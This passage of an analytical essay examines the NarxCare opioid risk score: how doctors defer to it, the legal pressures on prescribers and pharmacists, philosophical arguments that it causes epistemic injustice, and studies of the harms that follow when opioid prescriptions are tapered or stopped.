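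They gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and only 56% of the others. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, but the doctors still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was 0 for both.

The doctors' choices probably helped to hide the mistake. Because they treated fewer patients with the unfavourable label, they saw fewer of them recover on the drug. In the first experiment, doctors who treated more of these patients tended to think the drug worked better for that group. The problem would be most extreme at a clinic that refuses opioids to everyone with a high score, because its clinicians would never see how those patients would have done with the drugs and so could never correct their opinion of the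 score from experience.

The doctors in this experiment knew nothing about the patients except their labels, and had no knowledge of the disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been a reasonable strategy under those conditions. A doctor treating a real pain patient can take a history, examine the patient and hear their explanation, all of which might weaken the effect, but only if the doctor asks.

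### What prescribers and pharmacists fear

Most states require only a check of the PDMP prescription record, but if the state displays that record through NarxCare, the score appears with it. The software can also show yes-or-no warnings. One standard warning appears when a patient has had more than five prescribers of controlled drugs in a year, and another when she has used more than four pharmacies in 90 days. State administrators can replace these thresholds with their own. Bamboo Health says clinicians should use the warnings only as a prompt to look further, but a clinician could easily mistake a threshold set by a state agency for a legal limit.

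Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* describes how the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, also uses PDMP data to look for doctors and pharmacists who may be supplying too much. They can face investigation, loss of permission to handle controlled drugs, arrest and prison. Oliva doubts that clinicians' reliance on the scores is truly voluntary under these conditions.

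The case of Lesly Pompy, a pain and addiction specialist in Michigan, shows how an investigation can damage a doctor's career even if it ends in acquittal. According to KFF Health News, police and federal agents raided his office in 2016 because of his prescribing patterns. He lost his licence a year later and faced charges of illegal distribution and fraud in 2018. A jury acquitted him of all charges in January 2023, and he then had to try to get his licence back.

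Pompy believes that data systems played a part in his case. Companies sell such systems. Qlarant, a Maryland firm that works with federal and state agencies, told KFF Health News that its algorithms look for questionable prescribing. A promotional video lists court records, insurance claims and drug monitoring data among the sources they can analyse. The formulas are proprietary, and the company's chief technology officer acknowledged "some percentage of error" but stressed that people make the final decision. Doctors who refuse patients because of a secret score may therefore be worried that their own prescribing is being scored in the same way.

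Buonora and colleagues, who are clinicians and researchers, describe fear among their peers and worry about what happens when "our best judgment conflicts with fear of criminal liability". They note that many clinicians have abruptly cut or stopped opioid prescriptions despite the Supreme Court's reassuring 2022 decision in *Ruan v. United States*. The court held that to convict a doctor of unlawful prescribing, prosecutors must prove that she knew or intended that her prescribing was unauthorised. This protects doctors who make honest mistakes, but a doctor might still worry that a prosecutor would treat a high score as proof that she had been warned. *Ruan* also concerns only criminal convictions, and a licensing board can act against a doctor without one.

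Pharmacists have similar worries. Under federal regulations, a pharmacist who fills a prescription shares responsibility for whether it has a legitimate medical purpose. In 2022 CVS, Walgreens and Walmart together agreed to pay more than $13 billion to settle claims over their part in the opioid crisis. The settlements also require their pharmacists to look for signs of misuse, known as "red flags", and resolve them before dispensing. A pharmacist under these terms has a strong reason to take a high score seriously, and knows less about the patient than the prescriber does.

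Oliva goes too far when she writes that PDMPs were never intended for clinicians to use in improving patients' health. That fits the early paper programs better than the scores, since an emergency physician wrote the original algorithm. It is also hard to tell whether the pressure on doctors comes from the score or from the prescription itself. Investigators don't need a Narx Score to see how much a doctor prescribes, and a frightened doctor might refuse a patient on a high dose even if NarxCare didn't exist.

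### Obeying a score one doesn't believe

A simple calculation shows how a score can change a clinician's decision without changing her mind about the patient. Her expected cost from prescribing is roughly

chance of serious harm × chance of blame if harm occurs × cost of the blame

A patient with an ORS of 650 has a 1.2% risk of a fatal overdose, according to the earlier estimate from the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor has a 5% chance of being investigated after a patient's death if the record looked unremarkable, and a 20% chance if it showed a very high score. Her chance of being investigated over this patient is then about one in 1,700 without the score and one in 400 with it, even though the patient's risk is the same.

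Training can correct a doctor's misreading of the score. A doctor who thinks that a score of 650 means a 65% chance of death would be much less afraid if she learned the real figure. But training wouldn't change the decision of a doctor who already knows that figure, because the rest of her calculation depends on how a licensing board, an employer or a prosecutor would react. Refusing to prescribe also carries some risk for her, since the patient might complain that she abandoned him. She may still judge it safer, particularly if nobody is likely to connect later harm to the patient with her refusal.

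Researchers could distinguish automation bias from self-protection by asking clinicians both what they believe about a patient and what they would prescribe. Automation bias should change their beliefs, while self-protection should make them refuse patients they think are telling the truth. The nurse practitioner's "I can't" fits either explanation. The difference matters for Amirault because better evidence about her illness might persuade a clinician who believes the score, but one who is protecting himself needs evidence he can put on file and later show to an investigator.

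### The warnings against relying on a score

If Amirault's account is accurate, the nurse practitioner ignored Bamboo Health's warning not to use a score as the "sole justification" for refusing a drug. Adams's doctor did too, if he gave her his full reasons. Buonora and colleagues think that decisions based on scores alone are probably already happening, but they too rely on journalists' reports. These cases show that the warning can fail, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

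The warning's wording is also easy to satisfy. A clinician who gives a second reason is no longer using the score as the *sole* justification, even if that reason is "too many prescribers" and comes from the same entries as the score. The warning doesn't require her to open the prescription list or ask the patient about it.

A clinician may also see the score without seeing the warning. NarxCare can send the scores to a hospital's own software as separate pieces of data, and the hospital decides how to display them. The patient header may show only a three-digit number, with the explanation of how to use it left in the manual.

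The CDC gives similarly divided advice. Its guidance tells clinicians to consult PDMP data before prescribing pain medication. According to KFF Health News, it also urges special care to ensure that the information is "not used in a way that is harmful to patients". Both recommendations make sense, but the first is easier to enforce. A state can find out whether a doctor checked the database. It would have much more trouble finding out whether she used the information in a way that harmed a patient, unless the patient complained.

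These warnings address the problem of clinicians who trust the scores too readily, but they do much less for those who follow the scores out of fear. Bamboo Health states that the ORS isn't intended for law enforcement, but the underlying prescription records remain in a database that the DEA uses to look for suspects, and neither the company nor the CDC decides whether a doctor keeps her licence.

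## The argument that ignoring the patient is an injustice

A doctor who refuses to prescribe opioids because of a risk score may leave a patient in pain or in withdrawal. Some philosophers argue that he can also wrong her by treating what she knows about herself as worthless. On this view, she has grounds for complaint even if going without the drug does her no harm.

### Two ways to wrong someone as a knower

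The philosopher Miranda Fricker set out the idea of epistemic injustice in a 2007 book of that name. She defines it as a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower" and describes two forms. Black feminist writers had described similar wrongs long before, as Hummel notes in *Privilege Under Review* (2026).

In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than she deserves. For example, a woman tells her doctor that she is in severe pain, and he discounts what she says because he thinks women exaggerate. For Fricker, a prejudiced person resists evidence against his belief because he has some emotional stake in it, so a doctor who would change his mind after reading one good study is only misinformed.

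Hermeneutical injustice concerns the concepts people use to interpret their experience. Before medicine recognised postpartum depression, a woman who became severely depressed after giving birth might have thought she was a bad mother, and she had no words that would make a doctor see an illness. Fricker counts this as an injustice, not just bad luck, because women had so little say in the research that might have supplied the concept. No individual commits this kind of injustice. The variety that matters most for opioid scores occurs when a concept exists but misdescribes the person it is applied to.

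### Pozzi's argument

Pozzi argues that NarxCare causes hermeneutical injustice, and she builds the case in three steps.

Pozzi begins by arguing that a doctor who interprets a CT scan has earned the right to be believed through training and experience, but that NarxCare has not earned its authority. Its developers chose the inputs, the weights and the level at which a score becomes worrying, and the people affected can't examine or correct those choices. A doctor who learns something that should overturn a score can't enter it into the system. Pozzi also follows Oliva in arguing that such systems are judged successful when prescriptions fall, whether or not the patients who lost them were at risk.

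Next, she argues that this authority damages understanding and communication. A doctor who doesn't know why a score is high can't explain it, and a patient can't rebut reasons that nobody gives her.

Pozzi argues that the damage falls mainly on people who already tend to be disbelieved, including people with addictions, women, ethnic minorities and patients with complicated illnesses.

She calls the overall result "automated hermeneutical appropriation", meaning that the software sets what counts as risky drug use and neither the doctor nor the patient can change it. Medicine has its own criteria for addiction, which a doctor and a patient can discuss. The score instead uses a pattern of prescriptions. The patient may then correctly insist that she isn't addicted, while the doctor cites a number that isn't based on those criteria.

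Fricker's remedy is for listeners to notice when a speaker is struggling to be understood and to make allowances. Pozzi thinks this isn't enough here because the doctor also depends on the risk score and may face an investigation for ignoring it. She therefore regards doctors as partly victims too.

The software alone doesn't fully support the claim about meaning. Bamboo Health doesn't present either score as a diagnosis of addiction, so a doctor who reads 650 as "addict" has added that meaning. Pozzi's best answer is that a number can become a definition through use. If a clinic refuses everyone who scores above 600, then "too risky" means a score above 600 at that clinic, however the manual defines it. But the clinic's managers could drop the rule at any time. Hummel suggests asking of any medical AI whether people can still revise how they have framed the problem, or whether the tool has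 made that framing rigid.

Kathryn's case, Pozzi's main example, fits the label of hermeneutical injustice rather badly. At first she lacked information. Once she had traced the score to her dogs' prescriptions, she could explain the mistake in a sentence that any doctor would understand. She then struggled to get someone to act on it.

### The interviews with clinicians

Pozzi's evidence that communication suffers comes from two papers by Hildebran and colleagues, from 2014 and 2016, in which clinicians described how they used prescription monitoring. The 2014 paper drew on focus groups and telephone interviews with 35 clinicians in nine states.

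One clinician called the process "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the database "secret as much as possible". Another would make an excuse to leave the room and pull the patient's report. If the patient seemed to be lying, the clinician would come back, say "It seems like you haven't been very honest with me", and end the conversation without writing a prescription.

Pozzi thinks secrecy excludes the patient more completely than confrontation does, since she can't answer a record she doesn't know the doctor has read. Confrontation at least lets her reply, though to someone who has already decided that she is dishonest. Neither approach would have helped Kathryn, because a doctor who kept quiet would never have heard about the dogs, and one who opened with an accusation might not have believed her.

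The quotations are weaker evidence about scores, because these clinicians were talking about prescription reports. A doctor can withhold a plain list of prescriptions from a patient, or confront the patient with it, just as easily as a three-digit score. The interviews show that some clinicians used monitoring data against their patients, but not that scoring made this worse, and a few striking remarks aren't enough to establish how common it was.

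### The score as a sign of honesty

Pozzi's *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023) is about Fricker's other form of epistemic injustice. When we can't check what someone tells us, we look for signs that the speaker is trustworthy. Fricker's example is seventeenth-century England, where people took being a gentleman as such a sign. Pozzi argues that doctors now use risk scores to judge whether a patient is trustworthy.

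A patient with a broken bone hardly needs to seem trustworthy, because the X-ray shows the break. When a patient with chronic pain has only her word, the doctor has more reason to look for some other sign. Doctors are therefore most likely to rely on a risk score in the cases where it is least relevant, since it contains no information about pain.

A prescription record is still a better sign of credibility than a gentleman's rank. If a patient says she has had no opioids this year and the record lists six prescriptions, the doctor has a real reason to doubt what she says about her prescriptions. He is mistaken if he extends that doubt to everything else she says, or if he doubts her because of the risk score alone.

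A low score can also lead staff to discount what a patient says. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2023), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, imagine a patient with suicidal thoughts who asks for urgent help at a psychiatric emergency department. A model rates the need as low, partly because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer the patient elsewhere. They call this testimonial injustice because staff gave the model's rating more weight than the patient's report. They accept that urgent care might be the wrong place for some patients, but think clinicians should decide that by evaluating the patient. The equivalent with opioids would be a patient who says she is afraid of overdosing and leaves without naloxone because her score is only 150.

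Byrnes and Spear (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and Algorithmic Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare*, reach a similar conclusion without discussing Pozzi or opioid scores. They argue that patients already face a professional whose word counts for more than theirs, and that adding an algorithm the professional trusts makes it "two against one". They have little objection to algorithms that read scans or test results. They worry about broad judgements on how a patient's care should continue, and a decision to stop someone's opioids is one of those.

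### What survives without the disputed inputs

Pozzi took her list of NarxCare's inputs from Oliva, and Bamboo Health denies using several of them. Only some of her claims about who suffers depend on that list.

| Pozzi's claim | What Bamboo Health's published calculations show | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A history of sexual trauma raises women's scores above men's | No such input; the newer ORS gives men the higher score | No, for the published versions |
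| Distance and payment method raise some patients' scores | Neither appears | Unsupported |
| Criminal history raises the scores of overpoliced minorities | It doesn't appear | Unsupported |
| Seeing several specialists raises a sick patient's score | The Narx Score counts prescribers of controlled drugs | Yes |
| The system adds to the stigma of addiction | The newer ORS gives addiction medication the most weight | Yes, and more strongly |
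| Nothing a patient says can change the result | No input for it | Yes |

Even without the first three rows, the scores may still treat women or ethnic minorities unfairly. Groups may differ in their prescription histories for unfair reasons, and a prejudiced doctor can misuse an accurate score. But Pozzi can no longer show unfair treatment from the list of inputs alone. She would need data on scores and refusals in each group.

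Two of her other premises are overstated. She describes machine learning systems as too complex for people to follow and able to change their own rules, but the methods Bamboo Health describes are fairly simple, and patients are uninformed mostly because of secrecy. She also writes that the law requires doctors to follow the system's recommendations, but most states require them only to check the record.

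The core of her argument requires only that clinicians treat the score as authoritative, that this authority is unwarranted, and that a patient's account can't change the score. The weak accuracy figures support the second point better than any evidence of opacity does, because a fully transparent formula could still be a poor guide to one patient.

### Whether software can commit an injustice

A formula has no emotional stake in anything, so it can't be prejudiced in Fricker's sense. Hummel adds that a clinician who defers to a score out of automation bias needn't be prejudiced either. His disbelief might be careless and harmful, but it would be testimonial injustice only if prejudice caused it, and researchers have rarely tested whether prejudice causes clinicians to doubt patients. Hummel's demand for evidence of prejudice is fair. Critics of these systems often conclude that a doctor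 committed an injustice simply because he believed the computer, which doesn't follow under Fricker's theory.

Pozzi answers that the injustice has become structural. She borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that an institution can shut out people's testimony without anyone in it deciding to. This seems right about NarxCare, but it doesn't make the software the wrongdoer. People decided to display a score before the consultation and left patients without a way to challenge it, and those people can be blamed for this and can change it.

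In a published commentary, Gillett objected that Pozzi made medicine without algorithms sound better than it is, and that the injustice she described was no different from what happens between people. Pozzi replied in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023) that she had never denied the injustice in ordinary practice, but that scores spread it further and make it harder to escape. A patient whom one prejudiced doctor disbelieves can try another, who may well correct the mistake, but a misleading score follows her to the next clinic and the pharmacy. Gillett could answer that a note reading "drug-seeking" also follows a patient around, but a doctor can add a correction beneath a note, which he can't do with a Narx Score.

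Another commentator, Nguyen, thought Pozzi had neglected automation bias. Pozzi replied that training could correct that bias without solving the problem, because even a sceptical doctor would find it extremely hard to go against the score. This matches the evidence about doctors' fear of investigation, but it also creates a difficulty for Pozzi's argument. A doctor who believes his patient but refuses her anyway, to protect himself, has given her word full credit, so although he may have treated her badly, he hasn't committed testimonial injustice as Fricker defines it. Anderson's structural version covers the case better, because the patient's account made no difference to the decision, however much the doctor believed it.

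### Whether disbelief can be fair

The debate is about which reasons justify distrusting a patient, and nobody in it thinks doctors must believe everything they are told. Pozzi states in a footnote that a doctor with valid reasons to distrust a patient may disregard her testimony. *Patients, clinicians and open notes*, a paper that applies Fricker's ideas to medical records, makes a similar point about stereotypes, noting that doctors couldn't diagnose anyone without reliable generalisations.

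Hummel thinks whether ignoring the patient is an injustice depends largely on how accurate the tool is compared with doctors and patients. If a well-tested tool predicted the risk of addiction much better than they could, setting aside their views on that question might not be an injustice. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Morten Byskov. Airline passengers care a great deal about a safe flight, but the crew doesn't wrong them by not asking how to fly the plane.

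The comparison works only for questions on which the patient has nothing to add. She may have nothing to add about her statistical chance of overdosing, but she does about her pain or an odd entry on her record. A doctor who never asks her about these has failed to collect evidence he needs, so he can't defend himself by saying he followed the evidence he had.

Hummel nevertheless concludes that NarxCare does cause epistemic injustice. Independent validation is lacking, and in the study by Cochran and colleagues the people whom the score wrongly flagged tended to be in more pain. Patients and clinicians therefore know relevant things that the system overrides. But this conclusion is hard to reconcile with his own standard. He has shown that the people overruled had knowledge worth hearing, which Byskov treats as necessary for an injustice, but not that they were overruled because of prejudice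 or any other feature that turns an error into an injustice. On his evidence, it is safer to conclude that clinicians who defer to the score are making a serious mistake that may also be unjust.

He does see a danger in demanding proof. Fibromyalgia causes pain that standard tests don't detect, so a doctor who accepts only test results will never get evidence of that pain from those patients. In the same way, someone who demands the wrong kind of evidence that patients are treated unjustly could repeat the injustice.

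Hummel also argues that an epistemic injustice might sometimes be worth accepting for the sake of another goal, such as preventing deaths. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, connect epistemic justice more closely to such goals, arguing that it helps people keep real control over medical AI. Hummel is right that epistemic justice could conflict with other principles. But accepting an injustice would be a poor trade in the case of opioid scores, because so few of the people who died had high scores.

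### Whether a score could protect a patient

Doctors misjudged patients long before risk scores existed. Pozzi herself cites research that doctors often underestimate women's pain and that false beliefs about Black patients' pain tolerance lead to undertreatment. A consistent formula might do better. Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, argues that almost all of Pozzi's criticisms apply equally to human judgement, and that we can examine a model's biases in ways we can't examine a doctor's. We can run the same case through a model twice, changing only the patient's race, which is impossible with a past consultation.

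Suppose a young man's appearance leads a doctor to suspect him of seeking drugs. A low Narx Score, or a record showing one prescriber and one pharmacy, would count against that suspicion, and the two-against-one imbalance would then work in the patient's favour.

NarxCare is poorly suited to doing this reliably. It can undermine a suspicion of doctor shopping, but it can't support a patient's claim to be in pain, which prejudiced doctors tend to discount. A low score doesn't oblige anyone to prescribe, while a high one gives a prejudiced doctor a respectable reason to refuse. He could also take high scores seriously only in patients he already distrusted. The newer ORS usually makes matters worse for people with a history of addiction, who are among the patients with the most to fear from prejudice.

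Burns calls a system rigorous if people can question it at least as fully as they could reasonably expect to question a person doing the same job, and he concedes that current opioid models may not meet this standard. A patient can ask a doctor, "Would you think differently if those were my dog's pills?", but she has no way to ask NarxCare. Pozzi says she doesn't object to machine learning in medicine generally, so she and Burns disagree less about NarxCare than about how hopeful to be about its successors.

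### Measuring the shortfall in belief

If Hummel is right that claims of epistemic injustice need evidence, someone has to measure it. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose treating each kind of epistemic injustice as a gap between an ideal condition, I\*, and the actual one, I:

Δ = |I\* − I|

For testimonial injustice, the ideal is that a listener gives a speaker as much credibility as her reliability deserves. The gap from that ideal is |r − c|, where r is her reliability and c is the credibility she receives. The kind of index economists use to measure income inequality can then show how these gaps are spread across people and groups. The approach was tried on a simulation of a system that recommends content to users, so it shouldn't be taken as a tested tool for clinics.

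Suppose a clinic's later checks find that 90% of flagged patients told the truth about their drug use, but staff believed only 60% of those flagged, a gap of 0.30. If unflagged patients were equally truthful and staff believed 85% of them, their gap would be 0.05, and the difference would suggest that the flag makes staff believe patients less than they should. This difference wouldn't reveal prejudice, but the clinic could test for it by comparing Black and white patients who had the same flag and were equally truthful. A similar gap in both groups would point towards automation bias, while a larger one for Black patients would support a charge of testimonial injustice.

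The measure has three weaknesses. It requires knowing how truthful the patients were, which is possible for what they say about prescriptions but not about pain. Because it uses an average, it can also hide mistakes. If 90 of 100 patients are truthful and staff believe 90, the gap is zero, even if staff believed all ten liars and doubted ten honest people. Finally, it uses the absolute value of the gap, so believing patients too much counts the same as believing them too little, although Quaresmini and colleagues are mainly interested in patients being believed too little and leave excess credibility for later work.

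They don't claim to capture everything that makes epistemic injustice wrong, and one omission matters a good deal for opioid scores. A frightened doctor who believed every honest patient but still refused them all would have a gap of zero. To detect this, a clinic would also have to record how often a patient's account changed what the doctor did.

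## What errors cost and who bears them

A patient whose risk score is too high can lose her pain treatment and her doctor. If the score is too low, her doctor may prescribe a dangerous drug or overlook an addiction. Researchers have measured some of the steps that follow each kind of error, but nobody appears to have tracked patients from a wrong score through to its consequences. The case that scores harm patients therefore relies on good data about what happens when people stop taking opioids, and on much weaker evidence about how often a score makes them stop.

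### From a high score to street drugs

A doctor can sometimes resolve a false alarm in a few minutes. Bobby Mukkamala, a surgeon in Michigan, saw an elevated score when he was about to prescribe opioids after an operation. According to The New York Times' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024), he reviewed the patient's history and found no reason for concern. Other patients in the article faced more serious consequences. Nurses denied some of them opioids after surgery, several pharmacies turned others away, and some practices expelled patients for high scores without offering any appeal.

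For someone who has never taken opioids, a refusal means untreated pain. Someone who has taken them for years also faces withdrawal, because her body has adapted to the drug. Her doctor may stop the prescription at once or taper it by reducing the dose in steps. The CDC's prescribing guideline (2022) cites research linking tapering to patients later losing care altogether. A patient whose doctor drops her must find another, who will see the same score. Buonora and colleagues write that abrupt cuts in prescribing have made it harder for these patients to get primary care.

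Cutting patients' opioid prescriptions may also push some of them towards illegal drugs, which often contain fentanyl. By then a patient may have lost her tolerance, so a dose she used to manage could kill her. The claim that a high score can lead to an overdose is an inference. Large studies link stopping opioids to later overdoses, but the evidence that scores lead doctors to stop prescribing is weaker and comes mostly from patients who spoke to journalists.

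People who stop taking addiction medication can overdose within days. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* reports on people who started treatment after an overdose in the past year. Of the 2,605 who stopped buprenorphine-naloxone, 30 (1.2%) had another overdose between the second and fifth days after their last dispensed dose. So did 22 of the 2,577 who stopped methadone (0.9%), and seven people in each group died over the same four days. These patients were at unusually high risk and may have stopped for many reasons. But a pharmacist who refuses to fill a buprenorphine prescription because of a risk score could cause the same gap in treatment.

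### Overdose and suicide after opioids stop

The main studies of tapering and stopping opioids include patients who stopped for any reason. Some had recovered, some wanted to stop, and some had doctors who insisted. The studies therefore don't measure the effect of a risk score, but they give some idea of what might happen when a patient is refused opioids.

Agnoli and colleagues published the best-known study of opioid dose cuts in the medical journal *JAMA*, and UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021) describes it. The study covered 113,618 people who had taken more than 50 MME a day for over a year. After a dose cut of at least 15%, patients had 9.3 overdoses or episodes of withdrawal per 100 person-years (the equivalent of following 100 people for a year), compared with 5.5 at other times. The rate of mental health crises was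 7.6, compared with 3.3. Some of the increase in overdoses and withdrawal is unsurprising, because cutting an opioid dose can cause withdrawal, but that doesn't explain the increase in mental health crises.

A later study by members of the same team, *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022), compared 19,377 patients' outcomes before a taper with their own outcomes one to two years after it began. The rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher after the taper, and the rate of mental health crises was 52% higher. Comparing patients with themselves removes fixed differences between them, such as their upbringing. It can't rule out that something else went wrong in a patient's life around that time and caused both the taper and the later harm.

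In *Data and Design*, Oliva and Trafton (2023) describe a Veterans Health Administration study they worked on, published in *The BMJ* in 2020. (This is Elizabeth Oliva, not the law professor Jennifer Oliva.) The study followed 1,394,102 patients who had an opioid prescription in the 2013 financial year. By the end of the following year, 2,887 had died of an overdose or suicide. The hazard ratio in the table compares the death rate among patients who had stopped taking opioids with the rate among those still taking them.

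| Length of treatment before stopping | Hazard ratio | Overdose and suicide deaths per 100,000 patients, first 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 1.67 | 20 |
| 31–90 days | 2.80 | 40 |
| 91–400 days | 3.95 | 58 |
| More than 400 days | 6.77 | 104 |

Even in the bottom row, about one patient in 960 died in those 25 days. The ratios are still striking, because the patients who stopped had been on lower doses on average and fewer of them had a mental health diagnosis. Many people also stop opioids because an injury has healed, which should have made stopping look safer than it is. However, the researchers inferred stopping from the date a patient's pills should have run out. They didn't know why anyone stopped, how quickly, or whether the patient had pills left over or another supplier.

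The increase was much smaller in a study that left out patients with signs of misuse. Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, used insurance claims from 199,836 people on stable doses of at least 50 MME a day. They excluded anyone with more than three prescribers, repeated early refills or a diagnosis of substance use. They estimated that about 0.96% of patients on a steady dose would have an overdose or a suicide event within 11 months, compared with 1.10% of those who tapered, or roughly one extra event for every 670 people. Most of the increase came from suicidal thoughts and attempts. The risk was 1.28% for patients who stopped abruptly, but so few did this that the difference could be due to chance.

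Of the groups in these studies, this one most resembles patients who are falsely flagged because of their dose alone. Tapering seems to have done them slight harm and brought no safety benefit. For patients starting at 200 MME a day or more, the risk was 1.64% with tapering and 1.25% without, while for those starting at 50 to 89 MME there was no clear difference.

### Studies that find less harm

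However, *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (Zhou, Pak and colleagues, 2025) linked tapering to fewer overdoses among 12,866 Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California who had recently become long-term users of high doses. Over the next year, 33 of the 7,372 who began tapering within three months had an overdose (0.45%), compared with 42 of the 5,494 who did not (0.76%). After adjustment, tapering was associated with about half the rate of overdose. Only 75 people overdosed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the study didn't count suicides or mental health crises. Kaiser also ran a programme to support patients through dose reductions, and a patient who has just been expelled from a practice won't have that support.

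In *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality*, Yang, Prajapati and colleagues (2025) used data on about 89,000 older Medicare patients on long-term opioids. Patients whose dose fell by more than 40% a month had 26% lower odds of an overdose than those on a steady dose, but 28% higher odds of dying from any cause. Tapering may not have caused the extra deaths. The researchers measured dose changes over the 120 days before death and counted a patient with no prescriptions in the last 30 days as having reached zero. A patient who spent her final month in hospital might therefore look as if her doctor had stopped her opioids.

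*Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a study of patients in British Columbia, found no link between tapering and overdose among those without an addiction diagnosis. Tapering was associated with fewer overdoses among people who had such a diagnosis but weren't prescribed addiction medication. About 70% of the patients were on less than 50 MME a day, which means many of the cuts were small. The CDC cites another study in which stopping long-term, high-dose treatment was associated with more suicides but fewer overdoses, so a doctor who looks only at overdoses could see stopping as a success.

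A National Academies committee reviewed this literature in *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) and concluded that more studies of this kind were unlikely to settle the question. The review it commissioned found 31 studies. The largest with data on deaths, by Krebs and colleagues, covered 207,204 veterans. Veterans with large dose reductions had a 23% higher death rate than those whose dose stayed the same, but neither large nor small reductions made a clear difference to suicides. The committee noted that such results can change substantially with reasonable choices of method.

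The main difficulty is that doctors often cut a dose because they suspect misuse, and misuse itself raises the risk of death but rarely appears in the records. Timing can also bias the results. If researchers count patients as continuing treatment only after they collect three more refills, nobody in that group can have died before the third refill, so continuing looks safer than it is. Larochelle's team dealt with this by entering each patient in the analysis three times, as someone who stays on her dose, tapers or stops, and dropping each copy when her prescriptions no longer matched it. Few of the other studies did anything similar.

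Randomised trials would avoid both problems. The National Academies committee found 14 under way in 2024, but most are too small to detect a difference in deaths, and patients who fear losing their opioids may not volunteer. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* describes a project that aims to reconstruct individual suicides after dose reductions, with help from the people left behind. It could show how a refusal contributed to a death, but not how often this happens.

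Together, the studies give doctors little reason to expect that cutting a stable, long-standing dose will make a patient safer. There is a better case for early, supported tapering in people who have only recently reached a high dose. A risk score doesn't distinguish well between these groups. A Narx Score covers only the past two years, so a patient in her third year of steady treatment can look the same as one in her tenth.

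### When the score misses someone

A patient who buys sedatives on the street and has collected one opioid prescription may have a reassuring score. If her doctor relies on it and doesn't ask about other drugs, he may prescribe an opioid that is dangerous in combination with the sedatives, raise the dose later, and never offer naloxone. In Yang and colleagues' study, patients whose dose was rising had about twice the odds of an overdose and 51% higher odds of death compared with those on a steady dose. The National Academies committee also found more deaths among veterans who started on higher doses or whose doses increased.

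These figures share a weakness with the tapering studies, since doctors raise doses for people who are getting sicker. They also don't measure the effect of a low score. But they do mean that missed cases can harm patients, and a critic of scoring who counts only refusals leaves out patients who needed someone to intervene.

The other missed case is untreated addiction. Only 13.4% of Americans who might benefit from addiction medication get it, according to *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*. A low score may contribute to this if it leads a doctor not to ask about addiction. A high score doesn't ensure treatment, because a doctor can correctly identify an addicted patient, refuse her opioids and send her home. Larochelle and colleagues point out that guidelines recommend assessing and treating the addiction in such cases, not just reducing the dose. A patient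 sent home untreated is no better off than if the score had missed her, and she may be worse off if she now buys fentanyl.

A doctor is also more likely to learn of a patient's death if pills he prescribed are found in her blood, since his name is on the bottle. He may never find out that a patient he dismissed died of street drugs six months later. Oliva and Trafton describe a related problem for research, which is that medical records capture an overdose or a suicide attempt only if the patient reaches care and a clinician assesses her properly. People who have lost their doctors may be the least likely to reach care.

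### Who is likelier to be wrongly flagged

Several groups have a plausible complaint that scores wrongly single them out, but the evidence for each is very different.

| Group | What researchers have measured | What is argued or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People in severe pain, or who are disabled, retired, on leave or widowed | They were the likeliest to have a high Narx Score but low-risk answers in Cochran and colleagues' study | Poorly treated pain may lead them to more doctors |
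| People with cancer | About 20% of patients who met a common definition of doctor and pharmacy shopping had cancer | NarxCare probably flags many of them for the same reason |
| People with several specialists or a complex illness | No published rate of false alarms | The Narx Score counts every prescriber of a controlled drug |
| Rural patients | No published rate | They may have to use several distant clinics and pharmacies |
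| Women | No published rate | Critics' main argument relied on a sexual trauma input that neither published formula contains |
| People on addiction medication | It has the heaviest weight in the newer ORS | Clinicians may treat a sign of recovery as a sign of danger |

The cancer figure, which comes from research that Buonora and colleagues cite, means that one in five of the people flagged had cancer. It is not the share of cancer patients who get flagged. The researchers used a general definition of doctor shopping rather than NarxCare's formula, but the figure is still good evidence that seeing many prescribers can be a sign of serious illness.

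Neither published formula includes distance, so any disadvantage for rural patients would have to come from the number of pharmacies and prescribers they use. A patient whose town has one pharmacy might well appear less risky on that measure than someone in a city. The model's training data came overwhelmingly from urban areas, so it may be less accurate for rural people, either overstating or understating their risk.

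Although the newer ORS gives men higher scores, the Narx Score might still falsely flag women more often if they see more prescribers for painful illnesses. Doctors might also refuse women more often than men with the same score if they take women's pain less seriously.

Patients on addiction medication do have a higher risk as a group, so "wrongly flagged" doesn't quite describe them. The New York Times describes pharmacies repeatedly refusing to supply addiction medication to a patient with a high score. A more accurate score would not have helped him if the pharmacists had responded in the same way.

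### When refusing does more good than harm

A simple rule brings these costs together. Refusing a prescription is justified only if

p × q × L > C

Here p is the patient's risk of an overdose if she gets the prescription, q is the share of that risk that a refusal would remove, L is the loss from an overdose, and C is the harm of the refusal itself, including pain, withdrawal, lost care and any added risk of suicide. The left side is the expected loss that a refusal would prevent.

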